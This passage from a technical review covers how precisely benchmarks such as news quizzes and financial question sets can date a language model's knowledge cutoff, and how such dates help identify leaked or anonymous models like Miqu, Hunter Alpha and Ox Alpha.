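| Command A | Cohere | 19 February 2023 | April 2024 |
| Jamba Large 1.7 | AI21 | 19 February 2023 | February 2024 |
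| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 19 February 2023 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 26 February 2023 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 26 February 2023 | May 2024 |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 26 February 2023 | September 2023 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 26 February 2023 | January 2025 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Mistral | 26 February 2023 | July 2024 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | Mistral | 26 February 2023 | July 2024 |
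| Nova Pro | Amazon | 26 February 2023 | May 2024 |

The last drops are spread over 16 months, as one would expect from companies that collect data on their own schedules. Nine companies are very unlikely to have independently ended a training stage in the same fortnight. A common cause, in the questions or in the web text available to everyone, is much more likely. Pęzik and colleagues do not draw this inference, which is based on the results table in their LLMLagBench paper.

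The questions may have become harder around then, perhaps because the selected stories had received less coverage. All the models answered the same questions, so a run of hard ones would lower many scores at once. Where knowledge declines gradually, even a small dip from a few weeks of harder questions could lead PELT to place its step at the same date for many models.

OpenAI's two GPT-4o models fit this account. Both have a reported cutoff of October 2023, but only the smaller one, GPT-4o mini, has a drop in February. Harder questions or thinner coverage should affect a small model first. Grok-4, the highest scorer, also has no drop in early 2023. But Kimi K2 has one despite its trillion weights, so size can't be the whole explanation.

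Alternatively, the web text itself may have changed, either because crawlers captured less news from early 2023 onward or because several developers reused public datasets that end at about that time. RefinedWeb, the dataset behind FalconRW, stops in February 2023, and RedPajama's last Common Crawl collection dates from January 2023. Shared datasets would partly support the training-stage explanation, since the drop would then mark the end of a real block of data, but the drop still wouldn't be specific to Anthropic or Claude.

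Two controls would do much to settle this. The first is to test the same models on new questions about the same months, written from different news outlets. If the February drop disappears or moves, the original questions caused it. The older models that Li and colleagues used as a control would not be enough here, because a model that knows none of the events can only show whether the answers became harder to guess.

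If the drop remains, the second control is to run the quiz on a model with public training data, such as OLMo2, and count the documents about each event in that data. A fall in the count in February 2023 would suggest that the drop comes from the web or a shared dataset. If the count did not fall and the model had no drop, separate training stages would become a more credible explanation for the drop in the other models. Without these controls, investigators should not treat a February 2023 drop in an anonymous model as evidence of how it was trained. The model's last drop is a better guide to where its knowledge ends.

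## How precise is the estimated date?

A dating test gives a single month, or even a single day. For example, the PELT algorithm dates the last drop in the scores of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to 3 September 2023, which is where it split a dated list of questions. Different questions about the same months could have moved the split. The date also depends on the definition of a cutoff and the kind of test, and these often change it by more than the choice of questions does.

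### Resampling the questions

FinCutBench, the financial test by Li and colleagues, includes error ranges. It has 9,000 four-option questions, 200 for each of the 45 months from January 2023 to September 2026. Half are in Chinese about Chinese markets, and half are in English about American markets. Each model answers every question three times, and its score on a question is the share of correct answers.

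The analysis first checks whether accuracy falls at all. It tries every split of the months into an earlier and a later group, looking for one where accuracy in the earlier group is reliably above both accuracy in the later group and the 25% expected from guessing. A correction for the number of splits tried keeps the risk of detecting a fall that isn't real at 5% or less for each model.

If there is a fall, Li and colleagues fit a curve with a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau. Write *S* for the last month of the high plateau and *B* for the first month of the low one. Between them, the fitted accuracy in month *t* is

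accuracy(*t*) = low + (high − low) × (*B* − *t*) / (*B* − *S*)

The computer tries every permitted pair of months and keeps the curve with the smallest squared error. Li and colleagues use *B* as the model's cutoff. For Claude Haiku 5.5, *S* is October 2025 and *B* is June 2026, so the curve is halfway down in February 2026.

They then test how much the date depends on the choice of questions. For each month they draw 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, so that some questions count twice and others drop out. They do this 1,000 times and rerun the whole analysis each time. Here are five of the models:

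| Model | Estimated cutoff | Middle 90% of resampled dates | Resamples that gave a date | Resamples within a month of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | June 2026 | June 2026 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | March to June 2026 | 90.2% | 38.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | December 2025 | February 2025 to January 2026 | 99.6% | 38.2% |
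| Qwen3.5-4B | None | – | 7.2% | – |

Astra's estimated date is very stable because the model's accuracy falls by 50 percentage points between the first four and the last four of the 13 months tested. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, shows no reliable fall over 39 months. A few resamples still produced a date for it, so an investigator who fitted the curve without the preliminary check might report a date that came from noise.

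The estimated date for Sol, June 2026, is less certain than it looks. It falls at the late end of the range, and about half of the resamples gave a date at least two months away. Li and colleagues still label the range "Tight" because they use that word for any range of up to six months. The range is more informative than either the single month or the label.

More weights don't guarantee a more precise date. Qwen3.8-27B has less than a quarter as many weights as Qwen3.5-122B, but its estimated date range is only February to June 2026. Li and colleagues describe a long, gradual decline with monthly fluctuations in some of the Qwen3.5 models, so the curve could end at any of several points.

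The questions could also have become harder over time. To check this, Li and colleagues gave them to four Qwen2.5 models released before the months in question. These models scored close to 25%, as expected from guessing, but their accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points between the first and last four months. A drop of that size hardly matters for Astra, but it could account for more than a third of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 10.1-point fall. The remaining 6.2 points have a 95% interval of 2.0 to 10.5, which is still good evidence of a decline. Li and colleagues report this check for five models, not including Haiku 4.5.

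### How much can 200 questions show?

Haiku 4.5 scored 37.0% on questions about January 2025 and 27.2% on those about February, a fall of 9.8 points. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.370 × 0.630 / 200 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 200) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 points. (The true figure is probably a little lower, because averaging three attempts removes some of the luck.) The fall is therefore about 2.1 standard errors, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 19 points.

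That would be fair evidence if the investigator had chosen January and February in advance. But the analysis covered 19 months, or 18 pairs of neighbouring months. Even if the model's true accuracy never changed, at least one pair would show a fall this large about a quarter of the time.

The evidence that Haiku 4.5's accuracy declined at some point is much stronger, because that test pools thousands of answers from before and after each possible division. Its corrected *p*-value is 0.005, below the 0.008 threshold Li and colleagues set for that stage of the analysis, so they can be confident that the decline is real even if they are unsure of the month.

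More questions would help, but the number needed rises steeply as the fall gets smaller. Suppose that an investigator wants a fall of size *d* between two neighbouring months to be three times its standard error. If *p* is the typical accuracy, the number of questions needed per month is about

*n* = 18 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

This comes to about 390 questions a month for a ten-point fall like Haiku 4.5's, and fewer than 20 for a fifty-point fall. LLMLagBench has about 30 questions a month, so it can date a model like Grok-4 well but has little chance of finding the right month for a weak model.

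Li and colleagues also analysed the two languages separately, with half as many questions in each analysis. Haiku 4.5 had no detectable decline in either language. Haiku 5.5 could still be dated in both, to March 2026 from the Chinese questions and May from the English ones. Both dates are earlier than the June date from the full set.

### What the error range leaves out

Resampling shows how much the estimated date varies with the questions drawn from the same pool, but not how much it would vary with a different subject. Astra's range is a single month, June 2026, yet its cutoff is May on questions about overall market movements and July on questions about economic policy. The June date and its narrow range therefore apply only to this mixture of financial questions.

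Choosing a subject that the model knows well can make the date clearer. On the full set of questions, the estimate is December 2025 for Qwen3.5-122B and April 2025 for the larger Qwen3.5-397B. On economic policy alone, the estimates are March and April 2025, each with a range of six months or less. The policy questions probably give the better comparison, but an investigator should choose the subject before seeing the results, to avoid trying subjects until one gives the expected date.

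For *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for quarterly American statistics going back to the 1940s. It recalled unemployment and inflation accurately but missed many short-term swings in economic growth and industrial production. When they asked for quarters up to 2027, well past its cutoff, it supplied forecasts.

Unemployment is a poor choice for dating because it usually changes slowly, so a forecast for the quarter after the cutoff may be nearly as accurate as a recalled figure. Growth is harder to forecast, but the model's answers mixed the first published figure with later revisions, even when the question specified which one to give. A test that depends on when a particular revision came out would therefore be unreliable. Crane and colleagues also found that the model sometimes gave publication dates for statistics that were off by a few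 days, which is another reason not to rely on dates finer than a month.

### Last month known or first month lost?

Researchers also disagree about which point on a declining curve to call the cutoff. The monthly quiz averages for Grok-4 from September 2024 to April 2025 (1.60, 1.71, 1.25, 1.00, 0.23, 0.00, 0.07 and 0.00) are a good illustration, because four reasonable definitions give four different dates:

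| Definition of the cutoff | Date for Grok-4 |
|---|---|
| Last month of the high plateau | October 2024 |
| Last month before the largest single step | December 2024 |
| Last month above a tenth of the usual score | January 2025 |
| First month of the low plateau | February 2025 |

The plateau dates come from fitting Li and colleagues' three-part curve to these eight averages. All the dates are based on the same scores, so the four-month spread comes entirely from differences in definition. xAI's reported cutoff, November 2024, falls within that spread.

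If a model's knowledge falls off suddenly, the last known month and the first lost month are adjacent, so choosing one or the other as the cutoff changes the date by only one month. If its knowledge declines slowly, the difference can be much larger. For Haiku 5.5 it is eight months, so it could be correct to say that its knowledge "ends in October" or that it "ends in June". Anyone who reports a cutoff should therefore say which point it marks, and preferably give both points when the decline is slow.

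### Thresholds, temperature and compression

*HindsightBench* defines a model's cutoff as the last month in which its recall is above 0.1. For each month, it asks the model 20 times how the market moved on a given date. Recall is the share of answers that commit to a direction, so a month needs at least three such answers to pass the threshold. By this measure, the cutoffs of twelve models span 22 months, from December 2023 (Llama 3.1 70B) to October 2025 (Claude Sonnet 5).

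A model can name a direction by guessing, so the test also checks whether its answers are right. Three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights were right in 43% to 50% of months, no better than chance. They also kept naming directions for months their training data couldn't have covered, and the paper gives them no cutoff.

Changing the threshold from 0.1 to anything between 0.05 and 0.2 moves the estimated cutoff by at most one month for nine of the twelve models. The largest change is nine months, for Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6. Even for months before its cutoff, that model gives a definite direction in only about a third of its answers, so its recall starts closer to the threshold and small fluctuations can take it across.

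Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each token with the probability it computed, and lower settings favour the most likely token more strongly. The main *HindsightBench* results use a temperature of 1. When the researcher repeated the test on three models at 0.3 and 0.7, one estimated cutoff moved by four months. Doubling the number of answers to 40 moved none of the three estimates by more than one month.

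Temperature can change whether a month counts as known under this kind of definition, even though the model's weights stay the same. Suppose the model has a 12% chance of naming a direction and an 88% chance of saying it doesn't know, and one token decides between them. At a temperature of 1, its recall is 0.12, just above the threshold. At 0.7, recall falls to about 0.05, and at 0.3 to about 0.001, so the month no longer counts as known.

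Crane and colleagues found almost no effect of temperature on a different measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates of economic growth correlated at 0.79 with the true figures at temperatures of both 0 and 1. The two results are compatible because Crane and colleagues averaged numerical estimates rather than counting how often a rare answer appeared. They also found that answers weren't repeatable even at a temperature of 0, where only 42% of pairs of replies to the same question shared their first 50 characters, compared with 22% at a temperature of 1. An investigator should therefore ask each question several times at any setting and keep the setting fixed across models.

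People who share large models often compress them by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. This could affect the estimated cutoff of a leaked file, but limited evidence suggests the effect is small. *HindsightBench* compared three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. The 16-bit and 8-bit versions had the same cutoff, and the 4-bit version's was within a month of it. The paper also measured how much showing the model a date changed its market predictions, and this result was noticeably different for the 16-bit version. So, at least in the one model tested, quantization changed the model's behaviour without moving its cutoff by more than a month.

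### Different tests on the same model

A few models appear in more than one study:

| Model | Reported cutoff | News quiz (Pęzik and colleagues) | Market recall (*HindsightBench*) | Financial questions (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | September 2023 | December 2023 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | June 2024 | June 2024 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | – | October 2024 | February 2025 |
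| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | March 2023 | No date | – |

The two dates for Haiku 4.5 are four months apart, but they don't really conflict. October is the last month above a threshold and February is the first month at the low level, so the definitions account for one month of the gap. The other three are well within Li and colleagues' error range, which starts in July 2024. The market test also relies on a single fact per month. Asking about it 20 times measures the model's answer more precisely, but doesn't correct for an unusually obscure or memorable month.

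Another possible reason for the earlier date is that the market test lets the model say it doesn't know, which can hide knowledge that would show up if it had to choose, as it does in the financial test. On questions about January to September 2026, Astra got 53.8% right when it had to choose. When Li and colleagues added an "I don't know" option, Astra took it 96.4% of the time and was right on 98.4% of the rest. If refusals counted as wrong, its accuracy would be 3.5%.

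For Llama 3.1 70B, the news quiz gives a date three months earlier than the market test. A footnote by Pęzik and colleagues gives October 2023 instead of September as the likely cutoff, which narrows the gap to two months. The market test's date matches Meta's reported cutoff exactly, but this may not be independent confirmation, because Meta's chat template states the same date. If the template was active during the test, it may have caused the model to stop naming directions at that point. The model's knowledge could then become thin around the quiz date, even though it keeps answering until the market date.

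The agreement on Gemini 2.5 Flash is also weak evidence, because this model declines nearly all quiz questions about events after June 2024. If post-training caused these refusals, both tests would show a June cutoff regardless of what the model had learned about the following months. Agreement between two tests is most convincing when they could not both fail for the same reason. A quiz that allows refusals and a forced-choice test would make a better pair, as would a quiz and a perplexity curve.

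### Checks against reported dates

The broadest check on accuracy uses developers' reported cutoffs, which Pęzik and colleagues list for 23 models. Counting in calendar months, the last drop in the news quiz is within three months of the reported date for 13 of them, and the median is three months early. The largest miss is for Cohere's Command R+, whose last drop is about a year and a half early. The last drop is later than the reported date for only three models, and the longest of those gaps is seven months, for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

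Small models do worse. The last drops for Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b are seven, nine and twelve months early. But some large models also miss by a lot, including gpt-oss-120b at ten months. (OpenAI's own date, June 2024, makes both gpt-oss gaps a month shorter.)

The market test has a similar bias, with most of its dates earlier than the reported ones, by up to eight months. The financial test tends to give later dates than those reported. Of the five models with both an estimated and a reported date, three match to the month, while Astra and Sol are two and four months late, respectively. Part of the difference comes from defining the cutoff as the first month of the low plateau, the latest of the usual definitions. OpenAI may also report cautious dates for its models.

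These comparisons can't show how accurately a test dates the training data, because a developer may also choose its reported date by measuring what the model knows. Anthropic's "reliable" date for Haiku 4.5, for example, is five months before the model's training data ends. To check estimated dates against the training data, researchers need models whose data they can inspect.

### Checks on models with known data

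*Reading or Remembering?* searched the public text from the first stage of OLMo2's pretraining for statements and minutes published by the committee that sets American interest rates. The researchers looked for exact 14-word sequences that had not appeared in any earlier document from the committee. They found 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and none from 2023 onward. The latest was the statement of 2 November 2022, about a year before the December 2023 cutoff on the model's information card.

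The information card may still be right, since other sources may include later documents and the second stage of pretraining could have added more. Documents that seem to be missing may also be present in paraphrased form. But if a test based on these statements dated OLMo2 to late 2022, it would be correct for the source it used, though it would appear to be a year off.

Other researchers have deliberately trained models on data that ends at a known date. Yan and colleagues did this with DatedGPT, and the similar ChronoGPT family has a model for every year-end from 1999 to 2024. *Reading or Remembering?* tested models from both families by naming a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asking whether American economic growth had been above 2% in that quarter.

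The models did better than chance even on questions whose answers they couldn't have known. A ChronoGPT model with data up to 2011 had an AUC of about 0.6 on quarters from 2012 onward, where guessing should give 0.5, presumably because it had learned that some kinds of dates go with strong growth. Beating chance is therefore weak evidence of knowledge. The market test has the same problem, because stock markets rise in more months than they fall, and a model that always answered "up" would be right more than half the time. A better baseline than chance is the score of an earlier model of known date on the same questions.

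The growth questions could not date these small models. Five had enough quarters before and after their cutoffs for a comparison. Three of the five did better on the later quarters, and none of the five differences was distinguishable from zero. Yet two of the five were DatedGPT models, whose perplexity on company headlines does start to rise around their cutoffs.

This is the most direct evidence that access to the weights helps with small models. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because 100 yes-or-no questions about a single statistic are a weak test, and a good news quiz might have done better. But Gemma 3 4B, which is three times the size, averaged only 0.36 out of 2 on the news quiz for events before its last drop, so the smaller model probably has little knowledge that any quiz could detect.

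The yearly cutoffs of DatedGPT and ChronoGPT are too coarse to test a date to the month. Yan and colleagues also selected web pages by the year in which a crawler saved them, which keeps out later text but doesn't show how much text there was about the final months. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes another family of models, with 1.5 and 4 billion weights, trained on web text in date order, but the released checkpoints are also a year apart. Monthly checkpoints would make a much better test, especially if researchers gave each one the same quiz, headlines and verb-tense probe.

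Training in date order might make even that test too easy, because the model sees the newest text last and has less chance to forget it. Developers normally mix old and new text. All three families are also far smaller than current commercial models, so they provide little direct evidence about how precisely anyone can date a large one.

### What precision is defensible?

The ranges below are rough judgements based on the results above, not confidence intervals. "Small" means up to about 10 billion weights, but a larger model whose scores fall only slightly, such as Qwen3.5-122B, belongs with the small ones. The middle column gives the uncertainty in when the model's knowledge ends, for a chosen definition and subject. The last column gives the range where the developer's reported cutoff usually lies, which is wider because measured knowledge tends to end before the reported cutoff.

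| Model and access | End of measured knowledge | Reported cutoff, relative to the measured date |
|---|---|---|
| Large, questions only | Within about 3 months | From 4 months earlier to 9 months later |
| Large, with weights | Within about 3 months, with less risk that refusals or hidden instructions distort the date | From 4 months earlier to 9 months later |
| Small, questions only | Within about a year, and often no date at all | Up to a year later |
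| Small, with weights | The right year, or within about 6 months if news perplexity and verb tenses agree | Up to 9 months later |

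## How does a date help to identify a leaked checkpoint or prototype?

A date helps identify an anonymous model mainly by ruling out known models. If the anonymous model's knowledge ends in mid-2024, it is unlikely to be a copy of a model whose knowledge extends to mid-2025. But many models can share a date, and a prototype may have no released counterpart.

### Run the same test on every candidate

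Comparing an anonymous model's measured cutoff with the cutoffs that developers report can rule out the right candidate. On the LLMLagBench news quiz, the scores of gpt-oss-120b drop in September 2023, nine months before the cutoff that OpenAI reports. If somebody uploaded that model under an invented name, an investigator who compared the quiz date with OpenAI's documentation would conclude that it was some other model. Giving gpt-oss-120b the same quiz would prevent this mistake, because both dates would be September 2023.

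It is therefore better to compare one measured date with another. The questions, prompts, temperature and scoring should be identical, so that anything that makes one estimate too early does the same to the other. Developers retire old models, so it also helps to save the answers of likely candidates while those models are still available.

The whole curve contains more information than the date alone. Grok-4's scores collapse within a few months, while those of gpt-oss-120b decline over years. A changepoint algorithm could assign the same month to two curves as different as these. The investigator should also compare the scores before the drop, how steeply they fall, and the share of questions each model refuses to answer.

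Comparing individual answers gives still more information. Suppose two models each get 60% of the questions right. If their successes were unrelated, both would be right on 36% of the questions and both wrong on 16%, so they would match on 52%. Two copies of the same model should match on nearly all the questions. But unrelated models will also match on more than 52%, because the same questions tend to be easy for both. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, account for this by measuring the similarity between unrelated models' outputs and using it as the baseline.

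Wrong answers can also help identify a model, although a dating quiz scores them all as zero. If an anonymous model and a candidate both give the score of a football match as 3–1 when it was 2–0, and other models give other scores, the shared mistake suggests a common origin. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a test for customers who suspect a reseller of passing off a cheap model as an expensive one. The test uses numerical facts obscure enough, regardless of date, to be near the edge of what the genuine model knows. On common facts, other models matched the genuine model's answers 78% to 96% of the time, so those facts did little to distinguish it. On very obscure facts, the genuine model contradicted itself more than half the time. On facts in between, it repeated its own answers, right or wrong, 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave the same answers only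 44% to 79% of the time.

The test allows for the genuine model's own inconsistency. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 224 questions again, it changed 1.3% of its answers, so its true rate is at most about 4.4%, with 99% confidence. They then tested models that resellers advertised as Sonnet 4.6. One differed from the stored answers on 5.4% of the questions, which could be due to chance, but another differed on 13.4%, which is too many for chance to explain.

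Across 16 models, the test detected all 155 swaps of one model for another in the same or a cheaper price tier, including 12 between models in the same developer's family. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. But the models within each family differed in size, price tier or generation, so the results don't show whether the test could distinguish two post-trained versions of the same base model, which is often what identifying a leaked checkpoint requires.

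### How much is a matching date worth?

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the date with other evidence. The investigator starts with the odds between two candidates before the dating test and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one candidate explains the result than the other:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Let *a* and *b* be the differences, in months, between the anonymous model's measured date and those of candidates A and B. Let *s* be the standard error of such a difference when the two models are really the same. If the errors follow a bell curve, the likelihood ratio in favour of A is

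exp( (*b*² − *a*²) / (2*s*²) )

Suppose that A's date matches exactly, B's is six months away and the standard error is two months. The likelihood ratio is exp(36/8) = exp(4.5), or about 90 to 1. If the two candidates seemed equally likely before, A is now about 90 times as likely as B. If other evidence had favoured B by 20 to 1, A would now be only about 4.5 times as likely.

The result depends heavily on the standard error. The table gives the odds in favour of an exactly matching candidate:

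| Other candidate's mismatch | Standard error of 2 months | Standard error of 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 months | 1.6 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 4 months | 7.4 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 6 months | 90 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 9 months | 25,000 to 1 | 90 to 1 |

The last row shows how badly the mistake with gpt-oss-120b could mislead an investigator. Someone who compared the model's quiz date with OpenAI's reported cutoff would find a nine-month mismatch and might calculate odds of 25,000 to 1 against the correct answer.

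Odds that high are never justified, because they come from a bell curve, which treats large errors as nearly impossible, and dating tests sometimes fail completely, for example when a model declines every question after a certain month. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the test fails and returns an arbitrary date within a two-year range. The six-month mismatch then gives odds of about 30 to 1 instead of 90 to 1, and no mismatch can give more than about 44 to 1.

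If both candidates have the same date, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose three candidates start out equally likely, and two match exactly while the third is six months off. Their probabilities become 49.7%, 49.7% and 0.6%. More questions would make the third even less likely but wouldn't help distinguish the first two.

The anonymous model may also be one that nobody has listed. If an unlisted model could have any cutoff within a two-year range, an exact match favours a named candidate over an unlisted one by only about 5 to 1, because some unlisted models will have the same date by chance. If most new models have cutoffs within the same year, the ratio drops to about 2.4 to 1. A matching date is therefore much more useful for choosing between two named candidates than for showing that either is correct.

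### Models that tie

Ties are common among models from the same developer. These five come from the benchmark by Pęzik and colleagues, where scores range from 0 to 2:

| Model | Last drop | Average score | Declined, all questions | Declined, after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 1 July 2024 | 0.89 | 40% | 93% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 15 July 2024 | 1.14 | 18% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 22 July 2024 | 0.89 | 31% | 85% |
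| Llama 3.1 70B | 3 September 2023 | 0.74 | 43% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 September 2023 | 0.70 | 52% | 96% |

The three weeks between the DeepSeek dates cover only about 20 questions, too few to separate the models. The two Llama models have the same date, though Meta released them more than four months apart. DeepSeek V3.1 came out in August 2025, thirteen months after its knowledge of the news drops off. An investigator who assumed the usual gap of three to eight months would have looked for a release between October 2024 and March 2025 and missed it.

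The other columns do separate the models. If an anonymous model's scores drop in July 2024 and it declines about 60% of later questions, it looks more like R1-0528 than either of the other two DeepSeek models. But this is weak evidence, because an operator could make any of the three decline more often with one sentence in the system prompt.

R1-0528 has the highest average score of the three DeepSeek models mainly because it attempts more questions. On the questions it attempts, it averages about 1.39 (1.14 ÷ 0.82), while V3-0324 averages about 1.48. A fairer test of whether the models have the same knowledge would compare their answers question by question, using only the questions both attempted.

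### What a derived model inherits

Most ties occur because a developer makes several products from one base model, and each keeps roughly the same cutoff. The cutoff also stays roughly the same when an outsider downloads the weights and fine-tunes them (trains them a little further) for a new purpose. The DeepSeek models in the table each have 671 or 685 billion weights and probably share most of their pretraining. The two Llama models share both a reported cutoff and a measured one.

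A date can help identify a model's family, but it says little about which member of that family the investigator has. It may not even distinguish an official release from an internal prototype that the developer made months earlier from the same base.

Continued pretraining complicates this because it can add newer knowledge. If an anonymous model accurately describes events from six months after a candidate's cutoff, it isn't an exact copy of that candidate, but it could still descend from it. Missing knowledge is stronger evidence against descent. If the model shows no knowledge of the last year covered by a supposed ancestor, it could descend from that ancestor only if later training removed or suppressed that knowledge. An investigator should therefore treat identity and descent as separate questions, and use the six-month calculation above only for identity.

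### Miqu: a prototype with someone else's base

In January 2024, an account named "Miqu Dev" posted the weights of an unknown model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing downloadable models. An anonymous user then posted a link on the message board 4chan. VentureBeat dated the upload to about 28 January and reported that its page stated that the model used the same prompt format as models from the French company Mistral.

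People soon suggested that the model was a leak from Mistral, but the evidence was mixed. In a Hugging Face discussion opened by mrfakename, some thought it was Mistral Medium, which was then available only as a service. Others proposed a "frankenmerge", which combines parts of several models, or a different model trained on Mistral Medium's output. One participant thought it contained several specialist sub-networks, but another pointed out that the file had no component for choosing between them.

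The Hugging Face page *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*, where a user shared compressed versions of Miqu, compares the model with Meta's Llama 2 and CodeLlama. Miqu's setting for handling long texts matched CodeLlama's rather than the usual Llama 2 value. But its perplexity on ordinary text was below 4, close to Llama 2's, while CodeLlama's was about 5.5. The user concluded that Miqu was not a CodeLlama model and that its benchmark results were as expected for a fine-tuned Llama 2.

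In *An interesting yet useless consideration over the fp16 being out or not*, Nexesenex tried to date the smallest of the uploaded versions from its size, 25.5 gigabytes. Compression software from 2023 would have produced a larger file, so somebody must have made this one in January 2024. That is good evidence of when the uploader or a colleague compressed the weights, but no evidence of when Mistral trained them.

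Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, settled the question a few days after the upload, when he wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained that model from Llama 2 as soon as the company had access to its full computing cluster, and "the pretraining finished on the day of Mistral 7B release". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* gives the same account.

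Mensch's statement makes it possible to reconstruct most of the model's timeline:

| Date | Event | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2 | Retraining began on or after this date, unless Mistral had early access |
| 27 September 2023 | Mistral releases Mistral 7B | Pretraining ended on this date, so all the pretraining text is older |
| 28 January 2024 (approximate) | The weights appear online | All training had ended by this date |

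The retraining therefore took at most 71 days. Any post-training, including whatever made the model follow instructions, could have continued after September, so all training ended within the 123 days before the leak. The analysis still lacks *E*, the latest event that Miqu reliably knows.

The people in these discussions and reports compared Miqu's writing style, prompt format, settings, perplexity and benchmark scores, but nobody tested its knowledge of dated events. A news quiz would have been easy to run. It could not have identified Mistral, but it could have helped show whether Miqu was more than an ordinary fine-tune of Llama 2. Meta gives September 2022 as the end of Llama 2's pretraining text. If Miqu had known the news of spring 2023, somebody must have added newer text, and an ordinary fine-tune on instructions and conversations would have become an unlikely explanation. If its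 knowledge had ended in September 2022, the quiz would not have distinguished it from other models made from Llama 2.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes statistical tests of whether two sets of weights come from separate training runs, and one of these later confirmed that Miqu derives from Llama 2 70B. The tests also identified Llama 2 as the parent of Llemma, even though Llemma had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training. That much new text could change a model's cutoff considerably without hiding its parent. For leaked weights with a public ancestor, comparing the weights is therefore a much better test of descent than comparing dates.

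### Hunter Alpha: the right month and the wrong company

On 11 March 2026, a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many developers. Its page did not list a developer. When Reuters tested the model, its replies described it as Chinese and gave May 2025 as its training cutoff. Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (2026) noted that DeepSeek's chatbot gave the same cutoff.

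Other clues seemed to point to DeepSeek. Hunter Alpha's page listed a trillion weights and a context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) of up to a million tokens. Both figures resembled what Chinese media expected of DeepSeek's next model, V4. Daniel Dewhurst, an engineer who had analysed the model, thought its style of reasoning was probably the strongest sign. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, disagreed, citing differences between Hunter Alpha and DeepSeek's existing models in architecture and in how they handled tokens.

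Ozkul was right. On 18 March, the electronics company Xiaomi announced that Hunter Alpha was an early test version of its own model, MiMo-V2-Pro. RTHK's *Xiaomi admits being behind mystery AI model 'ambush'* (2026) reports that the head of Xiaomi's model team, Luo Fuli, had previously worked at DeepSeek.

The matching month was weak evidence, partly because the cutoff was self-reported and nobody has established where Hunter Alpha got it. It might have been the real end of Xiaomi's data, or the model might have picked it up from text that a DeepSeek model wrote. Hunter Alpha appeared ten months after that date, a longer gap than any between reported cutoff and release in the first section's table, which is a small reason to suspect that its data were newer.

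Second, the true source was not among the leading candidates. Even if a proper quiz had confirmed May 2025 for both models, the match would have favoured DeepSeek over an unlisted developer by about 5 to 1 at best. That is not enough to identify the developer, because several Chinese companies were building large models at the time. Adding the size and context window still wouldn't have been enough, because they matched only press speculation about a model that nobody outside DeepSeek could test.

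Measuring the cutoff date could still have helped here. If Hunter Alpha had accurately described news from December 2025, the May date and any argument based on it would have been wrong. Reuters doesn't report such a test.

### Ox Alpha: the right family and the wrong version

Another anonymous model, Ox Alpha, appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026. It accepted text, images and video. Users tried about 300 times to make it reveal its identity, without success. Six days after its appearance, the Chinese company Zhipu AI announced that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash, a new model in its GLM-5 generation.

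By then, Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, had already traced it to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 line. Xi's method has four stages, numbered from 0:

| Stage | Evidence | Result for Ox Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Archived copies of the platform's page for the model | Context window of 1,048,576 tokens at launch |
| 1 | The model's settings, compared with the platform's catalogue | Same main settings as GLM-5.3 |
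| 2 | Token counts for identical prompts | Same tokenizer as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 |
| 3 | Behaviour, including knowledge of recent events | Image and video handling fitted GLM, but knowledge seemed to end earlier |

In stage 1, Xi searched OpenRouter's catalogue of 422 models and found 48 with the same context window as Ox Alpha. Six of these also had the same limit on reply length, and three of the six had the same reasoning settings. These three were apparently Ox Alpha itself, GLM-5.3 and an entry for the latest GLM model. Xi reports that comparing input types then left one entry, presumably Ox Alpha's own, since GLM-5.3 didn't list video input. A strict filter on input types would have ruled out the right family, and Xi recommends flagging such a difference instead of discarding the candidate.

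Stage 2 relies on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenRouter reports how many tokens each prompt contains, including any hidden instructions. If two services use the same tokenizer and their hidden instructions stay the same, the difference between their counts should be constant, however long the prompt. A later check by Xi against the public GLM-5.3-Flash shows how this works:

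| Prompt | Ox Alpha | GLM-5.3-Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, Chinese | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Short, English | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Long, Chinese | 198 | 123 | 75 |
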